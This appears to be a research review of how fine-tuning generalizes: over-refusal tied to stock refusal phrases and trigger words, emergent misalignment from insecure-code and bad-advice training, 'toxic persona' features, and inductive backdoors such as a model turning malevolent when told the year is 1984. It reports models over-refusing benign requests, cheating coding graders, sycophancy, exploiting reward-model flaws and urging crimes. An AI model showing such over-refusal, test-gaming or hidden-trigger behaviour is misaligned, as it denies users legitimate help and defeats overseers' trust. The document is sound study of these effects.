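System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, show similarly uneven results. Anthropic describes Opus 5's over-refusal rates on benign requests as among the lowest of any recent model. In cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports very low over-refusal on requests about usage policy, wellbeing and bias. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the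 testing company Vals AI recorded refusals from Fable 5 on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Some of these refusals come from a classifier, a separate program that a developer can run to stop a request before the model answers. They aren't evidence about the trigger the model learned. Jordan found that a classifier blocked 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Opus 5, nearly three times as many as the model itself refused. Anthropic says its classifiers for the later Fable 5.1 will continue to block some benign uses as a precaution.

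Counting refusals by their opening phrases is no more reliable. Across all of Jordan's prompts, this method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 33%, compared with 21% from the judges, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. It put Opus 5's rate at 7% rather than 11.5%, because many of that model's refusals had conversational openings.

### Whether single words make the difference

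A high refusal rate on lookalikes doesn't prove that particular words cause the refusals. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested whether they do in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They took harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts that a model had refused and replaced the word that seemed to contribute most to the refusal with a milder synonym. Across eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, this lowered refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2. Because the synonyms kept the meaning, this is good evidence that wording itself affects refusals, although replacing one word made little difference in some models.

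Zhang and colleagues also added words such as slurs and sexual terms to the end of 20 harmless prompts that the small model Qwen3.5-4B almost always answered. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words. But in 99% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have refused because it misunderstood the request rather than because the word alone triggered a refusal.

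All eight models had already been through their developers' training, so these results can't show where the sensitivity came from. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced it to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. GPT-4o turned a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents into one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. It then rewrote the harmless version in three steps, each further from the original wording. An "uncensored" Llama 3 refused 71% of the closest versions and 45% of the most distant after refusal training mixed with ordinary examples. The figures for Llama 2 were 67% and 32%.

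Xue and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to associate refusal with the training text. Their baselines make this less certain, because both models already refused the closest versions more often before the new training. Llama 3's odds of refusal rose about 66-fold for the closest versions and 41-fold for the most distant, which fits this explanation. Llama 2's odds rose 7-fold for the closest and 14-fold for the most distant, the opposite of what the explanation implies.

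They also found false refusals that dangerous words can't explain. After refusal training mixed with about 22,000 ordinary examples, Llama 3 refused 96% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, counting responses that contained refusal phrases as refusals. If the model had learned a cue, the mathematics problems contained it too. Replacing the ordinary examples with 248 harmless versions of the harmful requests lowered the refusal rate on these problems to 1%.

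### Taking the stock phrase out of refusals

*Refuse without Refusal* attributes models' reliance on surface cues to the responses in the training data as well as the requests. Kim and Kim noticed that most refusals in a common safety dataset combine a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request", with a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They suspected that constantly repeating the statement leads a model to associate it with superficial features of the requests.

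The study fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with refusals. A larger model rewrote the refusals into several versions, while the harmful requests stayed the same. Some versions kept only one part of the refusal, and others moved the refusal statement. Two more dropped the statement and changed the rationale to either name the requested act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") or refer to it vaguely ("this kind of behavior").

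The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with. Higher is better for the harmless requests, and lower is better for the harmful ones in AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

| Refusals in training | XSTest, safe | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Statement in the middle | 58 | 52 | 3 | 3 |
| Statement at the end | 60 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
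| Statement only | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| Rationale only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Rationale naming the act | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |
| Vague rationale | 66 | 60 | 3 | 2 |

Just moving the statement away from the beginning raised compliance on XSTest by about 20 points, and removing it raised compliance by 32. The other three models gained 24 to 28 points from rationale-only training, while a 70-billion-parameter model gained 25 and a 72-billion-parameter model gained 37. Shorter responses don't explain the difference. When Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, making it about as long as a stock statement, Llama's compliance was 74%.

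Harmful compliance increased slightly. Rationales that named the act raised Mistral's compliance from 1% to 6% on AdvBench and from 0% to 8% on MaliciousInstruct. On four sets that included attempts to get around safety training, Llama's average harmful compliance was 20% with rationales alone and 21% with both parts.

As with An and colleagues' models, the odds of refusal show whether the models got better at distinguishing harmful requests from safe ones or just refused less often. When Kim and Kim removed the statement, Qwen's odds of refusing fell about threefold on the safe XSTest questions but only by a third on the harmful AdvBench requests, so it got better at distinguishing the two. Mistral's odds fell threefold on XSTest and fourfold on AdvBench, which looks more like a general drop in refusals. These ratios depend on the few harmful requests the models answered, so rounding alone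 could change them a lot.

### The internal analyses

Kim and Kim also measured how uncertain Llama was about the first token of its response, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

where the sum runs over all possible first tokens w. Entropy is zero when the model is certain. On AdvBench it was 0.04 after training with statements and rationales, and 1.11 after training with rationales alone, about as uncertain as an even choice among three tokens. On the safe XSTest questions the values were 0.25 and 0.84. The statement-trained model had nearly settled on its opening before writing anything, even for many harmless questions.

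They then blanked out the request's tokens one at a time and recorded how much the entropy changed. In 61% of the 79 XSTest cases they inspected by hand, the statement-trained model depended mainly on risky words, and in another 30% it depended mainly on words with little meaning. The rationale-trained model depended on meaningful parts of the request in 78 of the 79 cases.

The method favors the rationale-trained model, so this result is weaker evidence of a surface cue than it appears. That model's answers often begin by repeating the request, as in "Blowing up a balloon can be a fun and easy activity". Blanking out a meaningful word will disturb such an opening whether or not the word affects the decision to refuse. Because the method measures uncertainty about the first token, showing which words determine a refusal would require a separate test.

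### A wrong trigger or an easy phrase

Kim and Kim's main result has another possible explanation. If every refusal begins with "I'm sorry", training may simply make that opening more likely after all requests. Once the model has written it, a refusal usually follows, as Wang and colleagues' experiment with forced apologies showed. Rationales spread the added probability over many openings. Training may make "Counterfeiting money is illegal" much more likely and still leave it an unlikely answer to a question about balloons.

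Results from prompting support this explanation. Kim and Kim gave the Llama base model a few example exchanges, including three refusals, without fine-tuning it. The model complied with 52% of the safe XSTest questions when the refusals contained stock statements and 81% when they contained only rationales. The three refused requests were about revenge, torture and manipulation, so they are very unlikely to have taught the model to refuse questions containing "shoot" or "blow up".

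The effect of adding data fits this view less neatly. Kim and Kim raised the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048, which multiplies the odds of a refusal in the training mixture by eight if the ordinary examples stay at 1,024. With statement-only refusals, Llama's compliance on XSTest fell from 48% to 16%, a roughly fivefold rise in its odds of refusing. This is fairly close to what we would expect if training made the stock opening more likely after every request. With rationales alone, compliance stayed near 71%. But with statements followed by rationales, it fell only from 39% to 35%, even though these refusals also opened with stock statements. An easy phrase or a dangerous word doesn't readily explain why adding a rationale would prevent most of the decline.

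Kim and Kim ran two more experiments that varied the phrase. When they put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, Llama's compliance on XSTest dropped from 71% to 44%. The harm therefore doesn't depend on an apology, and any fixed opening that appears only in refusals may cause it. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised Llama's compliance from 39% to 55% but had no effect on Gemma's on the same test. It also raised Mistral's compliance with AdvBench requests from 1% to 10%.

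The best evidence for learned cues comes from an experiment with five words ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot"). Kim and Kim trained five versions of each model on the same 256 harmful requests, with a different chosen word for each version. Refusals began with a stock statement only if the request contained the chosen word, as roughly 51 did. The other refusals gave only a rationale. Kim and Kim then tested each version on 50 harmless questions for each of the five words. Averaged over the five words, Llama complied with 61% of the questions containing a version's own chosen word, while the other four versions complied with 72% of the same questions. The gap was between 8 and 15 percentage points in all four model families.

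If the opening were equally easy to produce after any request, it wouldn't depend on the chosen word, so the models must have used the requests to learn where the statement belonged. They learned this correctly, because the chosen word did mark the requests that got the statement in training, but they wrongly extended it to harmless questions, which the safety examples never included. The effect of 8 to 15 points is much smaller than the 32 points Llama gained from removing the statement altogether, so learned cues probably account for only part of the main result.

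### How the judges counted refusals

Kim and Kim used the same language model to judge all responses but gave it different instructions for harmful and harmless requests. For harmful requests, a response counts as compliance if it makes any attempt to provide what the user asked for. A rationale alone doesn't, so it counts as a refusal even if it contains no explicit refusal. This rule seems fair, and the judge's labels matched the known labels for 98% of 120 test responses.

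The instructions for harmless requests are stricter. A response counts as a refusal if it contains any refusal, disclaimer or ethical caution, even if it then gives the requested information. One response to a question about shooting a goal in football apologizes for having no physical abilities before offering tips, so it counts as a refusal. The rule is the same for every model, but it will most heavily penalize models trained to begin with an apology.

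Some of the 32-point gap may consist of useful answers that begin with an apology, which the strict judge counts as refusals. The human check doesn't show how many, because people read only responses from the rationale-trained Llama and none from the statement-trained models. They judged that it had complied with 74% of the XSTest questions, close to the strict judge's 71%, while the judge's figure under more lenient instructions was 81%. But the human raters weren't told to count an apology followed by an answer as a refusal. Kim and Kim repeated the evaluation with GPT-5.1 and got a gap of the same size, but they used the same criteria.

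*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) suggests that stock refusals needn't cause so many errors. Its model, trained on one fixed refusal, refused 9.2% of the safe XSTest questions and 76.0% of the unsafe ones, according to a GPT-4o judge that also recognized polite explanatory refusals. Kim and Kim's Llama, trained on statements alone, failed to comply with 52% of the safe questions. The studies differ in more than their judges, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from the scoring.

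### Separating cues from pretraining

The pretraining view can explain much over-refusal without any cue from the training requests. An and colleagues trained one Llama model only on responses, so it couldn't have learned to associate refusal with words in the training requests. It still made more false refusals than the version trained on request-response pairs, so seeing the requests seems to have helped that version more than it misled it.

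Pretraining can't explain why the stock statement followed the words Kim and Kim chose. It also can't easily explain why "Thank you for asking!" became associated with caution, since thanks are not especially likely after a dangerous request. Fine-tuning on pairs must have taught the models both associations.

Kim and Kim's five words don't distinguish the views well, however, because "kill" and "steal" were probably associated with refusal before fine-tuning. A cleaner experiment would use a word without that association, such as "lantern". Two copies of a base model would train on identical sets of refusals and answers. The word would appear in half of the harmful requests for the first copy and in the same number of harmless requests for the second. If fine-tuning only changes how common each response is, the two copies should refuse new harmless questions about lanterns equally often.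 If it attaches refusal to surface cues, the first copy should refuse more of them.

A third copy, trained only on the responses, would show how many false refusals occur when the model has no requests to learn from. The test should also include harmful requests without the word "lantern". A copy that relied on the word would answer more of these requests, an error that over-refusal benchmarks can't detect.

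## The view that models infer a character, which sets the scope

According to the character view, training examples are evidence about who is speaking, and the trained behavior appears wherever that speaker would show it. The behavior can therefore appear on requests that share no words or topic with the training data. For example, a refusal to explain how to build a bomb could come from someone who wants to prevent harm or from someone who is afraid of getting into trouble. Both would refuse every weapons request in a training set, but only the frightened one would hesitate over a question about blowing up a balloon.

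Like the pretraining view, this one holds that fine-tuning draws on what the model learned in pretraining, in this case how different kinds of people write. But it implies that making one response more likely also makes the model more likely to say whatever else the sort of person who gives that response would say.

### Examples as evidence about the speaker

In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, pretraining gives a model a range of hypotheses about what the assistant is like. Each training example then adds weight to the hypotheses that predicted the response and takes weight from those that predicted something else. They put this in words, but it amounts to Bayes' rule applied to characters:

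P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × Π P(response | request, character)

where Π multiplies over all the examples. The example below has three possible characters and training examples in which the assistant writes insecure code. Suppose that, after an ordinary coding request, a careful assistant writes insecure code 5% of the time, a careless coder 50% and a saboteur 80%. If the user asks for insecure code to use in a security class, all three write it equally often. These numbers are invented.

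| Character | Before training | After three examples, no reason given | After three examples, requested for teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful assistant | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| Careless coder | 1% | 19% | 1% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 79% | 1% |

The careless coder and the saboteur would behave differently outside coding. The careless coder might give kind marriage advice, for example, but the saboteur would try to do damage. How far the behavior spreads therefore depends on which character fine-tuning makes more probable, and that depends partly on how common each was in pretraining. The training responses are also more likely from some characters than from others, so ordinary fine-tuning can favor one character over another. It could not do this with refusal rules that all fit the training refusals perfectly.

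On this view, the wording of a trained response also matters. A developer who wants a model to keep its system prompt confidential could train it to say either that it doesn't know what the prompt contains or that it can't share the contents. Both would work, but Marks and colleagues predict that the first would make the assistant more willing to lie elsewhere, because the answer is false. They report no experiment on this.

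Taken literally, the formula predicts too large an effect. In the table, three examples were enough to make the saboteur the most likely character, so thousands should make the model behave like one nearly all the time, and real models don't. Marks and colleagues themselves think the available evidence doesn't support treating fine-tuning as pure updating on evidence.

### Insecure code with and without a reason

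The best-known evidence for the character view is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example produces bad behavior on unrelated topics. In *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The requests didn't ask for security flaws, and the answers didn't mention them.

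The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary (2026). It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. In answer to one philosophical question, it said that AI should enslave humanity. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, but 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

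The most telling control kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for it for a purpose such as a computer security class. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Both datasets contain the same responses, so a mechanism that only changes how common each response is would produce the same model from either one. The difference must come from the requests, and the character view explains it simply, because someone who gives insecure code to a teacher who asked for it is being helpful, while someone who slips it to an unsuspecting user is not.

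Betley and colleagues found that models trained to comply with harmful requests behaved quite differently from these models, so these models had done more than lose their refusals. The effect also appeared in base models, so it doesn't depend on earlier safety training.

A referee of the article offered a simpler explanation for the control result. The teaching requests may provide strong "contextual anchors", so that whatever the model learns from the insecure code affects its answers to similar requests but not to questions about, say, philosophy. This is the surface-cue view applied to a whole request. To distinguish the two explanations, one would have to ask the control model unrelated questions in a teaching context. If the model had inferred a helpful character, its answers should still be harmless. Later work on conditional misalignment suggests that after some interventions meant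 to prevent emergent misalignment, models still show it in such contexts.

The control also doesn't work equally well in every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller open model, and sampled 400 answers to the original eight questions from each fine-tuned version. The versions trained on unexplained insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version 4.5% to 8.0%. The expected difference appeared only in the first training step, which raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more for the unexplained code. But a first step on harmless chat raised that probability more than would be expected from either dataset, and it aligned more strongly with that change than insecure code did. With rates this low, the model may be too weakly misaligned for a good test.

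### Persona features inside the model

If fine-tuning strengthens a character from pretraining, researchers should be able to find that character inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) looked for it in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They trained the autoencoder on pretraining text, then compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning.

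OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a model on bad advice as well as on insecure code. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on any set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers didn't. In an example from their *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asks a model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, and its first three ideas are robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

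From 2.1 million features, Wang and colleagues picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and from those the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding the top feature to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity reduced their misalignment. The increase in this feature's activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

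The researchers selected this feature because it controls misalignment, so that control is less informative than what activates the feature. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it is active when a user tries to get around safety training by giving the model a persona to play. They named it the "toxic persona" feature. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and a search through a million web documents linked the features to stories about villains and domination.

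An experiment with reinforcement learning also supports this view. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so the training contained no text by a malicious author for the model to copy, but the model still became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes referred to itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

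The misalignment was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code removed it from the model trained on insecure code, and a similar number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5%. This fits the idea that fine-tuning had changed how strongly the model favored each of two characters without removing either. But the model retrained on health answers still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the coding habit partly remained after the character that was supposed to explain it had mostly disappeared.

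Nadaf looked for the character before any bad training took place. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same responses twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated topics. Removing this part of the activity throughout fine-tuning lowered misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size changed nothing. However, the first removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so it may have blocked learning altogether rather than the spread of that behavior.

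*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival account in which no new character takes over. Instead, harmful fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. To test this, the paper proposes repeating the fine-tuning with an added penalty for changing how the model answers questionnaires in the voice of other characters. If the assistant still became harmful, the damage would not be needed to explain the harmful behavior.

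### Whether "persona" explains or renames the result

The main objection to the character view is that it may only redescribe known results. One can say that the model inferred a villain if a behavior spreads widely, or a character who does this only at work if it doesn't. The referee who proposed contextual anchors also thought the evidence too weak to show that models learn misaligned personas, since most of the models' answers remained normal. Betley and colleagues replied by pointing to the features OpenAI had found.

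The persona selection model leaves a lot of room for such explanations. Marks and colleagues accept that the assistant's traits can vary with the conversation, and they don't claim that its character accounts for everything it does. These qualifications are sensible, but they make the theory harder to refute. OpenAI recommends asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on" and how that person would behave elsewhere. Two people could answer this differently for the same dataset, as the careless coder and the saboteur show.

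Answering the objection requires predicting how far a behavior will spread before seeing it spread. Two studies from late 2026 try to do this.

### Distance from the default persona

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that an assistant's default persona, the character it plays when nothing else is asked for, influences its behavior even when a system prompt calls for another character. Training under a prompt that leaves the model close to its default persona should therefore change its behavior everywhere, while training under a prompt for a very different character should mostly change that character.

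They taught Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly about mathematics, praising and confirming a user's arithmetic, and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They modeled the goblin behavior on a case at OpenAI, where a habit rewarded in a nerdy persona spread beyond it. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for every pairing of a behavior with one of 15 system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", descriptions of a merchant and a cyborg, and a string of random characters.

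The narrowness of a behavior is how often it appears under its training prompt minus how often it appears, on average, under other prompts that don't ask for it. If a model mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and 10% elsewhere, its narrowness is 50 points. The distance from the default persona comes from the model before fine-tuning:

d(s) = average over middle layers of [1 − cos(μ(s), μ(default))]

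Here μ(s) is the model's internal activity at the last token of the input, averaged over 10,000 web texts placed after system prompt s. The cosine is 1 when two activity patterns point in the same direction, so a prompt that hardly affects the model has a distance near zero.

Behavior was narrower when the distance was greater, with an average correlation across the four behaviors of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. These are good results for a measurement that uses no information about the behavior, but they leave about half of the variation unexplained in Qwen and more in Llama. Zhao and colleagues say that distance predicts which training prompts will produce narrower behavior than others, but not how far a given behavior will spread. They tested only fixed system prompts, so the result may not hold when a long conversation or a document sets the context.

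A correlation doesn't show that distance itself matters, so they also changed the distance. Before teaching a behavior, they used unrelated web text to train Qwen to respond under one prompt as it normally would under another. The table shows the narrowness, in points, of the behaviors they then taught under the playful-mentor prompt.

| Earlier training | Distance from default | Goblins | Confirming answers | Cheating on tests |
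|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor responds like the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor responds like an amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor responds like a competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| "Echo" responds like an amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Moving the mentor close to the default broadened all three behaviors, as predicted. In the control (last row), the earlier training involved two other characters and barely changed the mentor's distance, but narrowness still fell by 9 points for confirming answers and rose by 7.5 for cheating. Extra training alone can evidently shift these figures by that much, so the 10.6-point drop in narrowness for goblins is weak evidence. The drops of about 20 points for the other two behaviors are more convincing.

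These results answer part of the objection, because Zhao and colleagues measured the distance before the behavior existed. But they don't show that the distance has much to do with character. A random string has a distance too, although it describes nobody. The measure may simply capture how different a prompt makes the model's internal activity. Any learner could more easily confine a behavior to a context that it represents very differently from others. Similarly, training the mentor to respond like the default teaches the model to ignore the mentor prompt, and a behavior can hardly stay attached to a prompt the model ignores.

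Their method for containing behaviors raises the same doubt. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty for any change in how the model responds without a system prompt. With Qwen trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. The penalty worked just as well when Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on risky financial advice under a prompt containing only a session number. Misaligned answers under other prompts fell from 48.8% to 3.3%. Preserving the model's default responses therefore helps to contain a behavior even when the training prompt describes no character.

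The character view doesn't easily explain one of their comparisons. They trained Qwen by reinforcement learning on coding problems with a grader it could cheat, and the prompt explained the loophole and allowed the model to use it. Like writing insecure code requested for teaching, cheating with permission should be weak evidence about the assistant's character. Yet after this training, the model cheated 39% of the time when the prompt forbade it, compared with 54% after training without permission. The new penalty kept cheating at or below 0.2% under all four test prompts.

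### Predicting spread from the in-domain rate

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied spread between topics instead of system prompts. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice on one topic, such as medicine, and measured how often the models did so there (in-domain) and on other topics, such as home repairs (out-of-domain). They did the same for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Across models and training settings, the two rates followed

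Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 1.28 and 10% becomes about −1.28. The intercept α sets how often the behavior appears out-of-domain when the in-domain rate is 50%, and the slope β sets how quickly the out-of-domain rate rises with the in-domain rate.

For medicine and home repairs, a single line explained 97% of the variation across all the models. Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether lines fitted to four models could predict the fifth. These lines explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B was one exception, with a slope of 0.16 between extreme sports and medicine, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

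Common ways of restraining training, such as penalizing large weights or limiting the complexity of the changes, mostly moved models along the same line. They reduced the spread of unsafe advice by making the model learn less of it. Restricting training to the last three layers, however, made the line flatter for all ten pairs of topics. For medicine and home repairs, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, while training only the last three gave 0.37.

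The table applies these two slopes with an invented intercept of −0.5 for both.

| Unsafe advice in-domain | Out-of-domain, slope 0.63 | Out-of-domain, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 62% | 49% |
| 99% | 83% | 64% |

With the same intercept, the flatter slope reduces spread when the in-domain rate is above 50% and increases spread when the rate is below that. This helps explain why Mukherjee and colleagues claim a benefit only once the model has learned the behavior well.

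Inference about a character alone can't easily explain the effect of the layers. The examples are the same whichever layers a developer trains, so they provide the same evidence about who is speaking, yet the behavior spreads by different amounts. Steering doesn't explain the difference either, since adding unsafe activity worked best in the middle layers and showed no consistent change in slope with depth. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the behavior was about as common on new topics as on the training topic.

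The formula makes the required predictions, but only after someone has measured both rates in other models for the same pair of topics. It also doesn't depend on models inferring a character. Mukherjee and colleagues borrowed it from research on classification, where a classifier's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar data in the same way. They define a persona as a consistent pattern of behavior that can be described briefly, so any behavior that spreads between topics counts as one.

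A prediction that depended on the character would specify which other behaviors appear, not just how often. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared models trained on obviously wrong advice with models trained on subtly wrong advice. Obviously wrong advice, which can sound like a joke, more strongly activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and models trained on it gave more satirical or absurd answers to other questions. Models trained on subtly wrong advice were less likely to recommend crimes. This is what one would expect if the two datasets suggested different speakers, but Wang and colleagues noticed the pattern afterward, and they compared the sarcasm feature with the satirical answers using only one training run per dataset.

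## The view that models infer unstated rules, including triggers they never saw

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on chats in which the assistant gives distances in kilometers to users in Lyon, Osaka and Lima, and in miles to users in Denver and Tampa. No example explains the choice. If the model then uses kilometers for a user in Nairobi, a city absent from the data, it may have inferred a rule to use the units of the user's country. According to the rule view, models infer such rules from separate examples and so respond to triggers that never appeared in training.

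The example also shows why the view is hard to test. Text about Nairobi usually gives distances in kilometers, so the model could have chosen the right unit from pretraining alone.

The view depends on out-of-context learning, which means acting on a fact or rule that the training data imply but the prompt doesn't contain. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial steps, none of which appear in the text the model is working from. The steps may happen inside the network as it processes a prompt, or during training. Evans concedes that researchers often can't be sure whether a model reasoned or memorized.

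### Described habits and hidden facts

Early experiments tested whether a model would act on a habit that its training data described but never demonstrated. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) wrote descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. They fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on the descriptions and then asked it to respond as one of the chatbots, without mentioning the habit. When the data repeated each description word for word, the model followed the habit at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. With 300 paraphrases of each description, it did so 17% of the time. When the prompt identified a chatbot only indirectly, for example by the company that made it, the model had to combine information from two documents, and the best model followed the habit 9% of the time.

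The descriptions stated the trigger, the chatbot's name, so the model didn't have to infer it. Another of their experiments comes closer to testing an unstated rule. Two invented news sources gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of these, the data also included a description with no source, and these unattributed descriptions agreed with one news source more often than with the other. The data included no statement about which source to trust. When the unattributed descriptions agreed with one source 75% of the time, GPT-3 gave that source's version for 92% of the other 20 chatbots.

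A trigger learned from descriptions can also be fragile. Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write film reviews as the chatbot Pangolin, with a modest reward for positive reviews and a much larger one for reviews in German. The model soon answered in German 88% of the time, while a version that had never read about Pangolin didn't discover the larger reward. But the first model then tended to answer in German even when the prompt named other chatbots.

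Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, removed the description as well. They gave five cities code names and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements, each giving a city's distance or direction from a known place at least 2,000 kilometers away. One statement put "City 50337" 16,900 kilometers from Sydney, which is true of every point on a huge circle. Fixing a location usually takes three distances, so no single statement reveals that the city is Paris. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. They could also use the city's identity to answer other questions, giving 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighboring countries.

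The researchers found that models could combine a lot of evidence. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. For 22 of 24 fine-tuned models, the researchers could tell which coin the model had trained on from the probabilities it gave to the two biases.

The models did much worse when the hidden rule had no name. In one task, each training example applied one of two functions, such as x − 1 or 3x, without naming the function. When asked which pair of functions produced the data, models beat the baseline but performed poorly. This matters for triggers because a set of refusals doesn't usually come with a name for the rule behind it either.

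### Triggers missing from the training examples

Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on benevolent goals that match those of the good Terminator in the film *Terminator 2*, according to the abstract of their *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), quoted in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026). When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film, which is set in that year. The researchers call this an inductive backdoor, because the model learned both the hidden trigger and the behavior by generalizing from training data that contained neither.

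Surface cues can't explain this result, since the data contained no 1984 for the model to associate with malevolence. Making benevolent answers more common can't explain it either, since that should make malevolent ones rarer everywhere. One way to explain it is to suppose that the model infers something hidden, z, that the training examples have in common:

P(behavior | prompt, data) = Σ P(z | data) × P(behavior | prompt, z)

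where the sum runs over the possible values of z. Suppose that fine-tuning leads a model to treat the assistant as the Terminator with probability 60% and as an ordinary kind assistant with probability 40%. Suppose also that the Terminator would give malevolent answers 90% of the time in 1984 and 2% of the time in other years, and that the kind assistant never would. The model then gives malevolent answers 54% of the time when told that it is 1984, and about 1% of the time otherwise. These numbers are invented.

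The model had to work out from the goals in fine-tuning which character it was playing, but what happens in the story in 1984 was already in its pretraining data. The result therefore supports the character view as much as the rule view.

The same is true of two other experiments in the abstract. A model trained to give outdated names for birds behaved as if it were the 19th century in other contexts too, citing the telegraph as a major recent invention. Another model, trained on 90 individually harmless details that matched Hitler's biography, adopted a Hitler persona. In both cases the model had to infer what the examples had in common, and could then draw on what it had learned about the period or the man in earlier training.

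A better test of rule inference needs triggers that the model couldn't have learned in pretraining. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues came close by inventing flaws in reward models, the programs that score an assistant's responses during reinforcement learning. They first trained a model on documents describing 52 such flaws, each with its own trigger. For example, reward models supposedly overrate recipes that contain chocolate and Python code that uses a certain style of variable name. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws. They left out the other five by removing demonstrations to which any of them could apply and giving no reward for exploiting them.

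The documents alone hardly changed how often the model exploited any of the flaws, but after the further training it exploited the five untrained flaws substantially more often. The model may have learned a rule of doing whatever reward models score highly, but a looser association between flaws it had read about in similar documents would also explain the increase.

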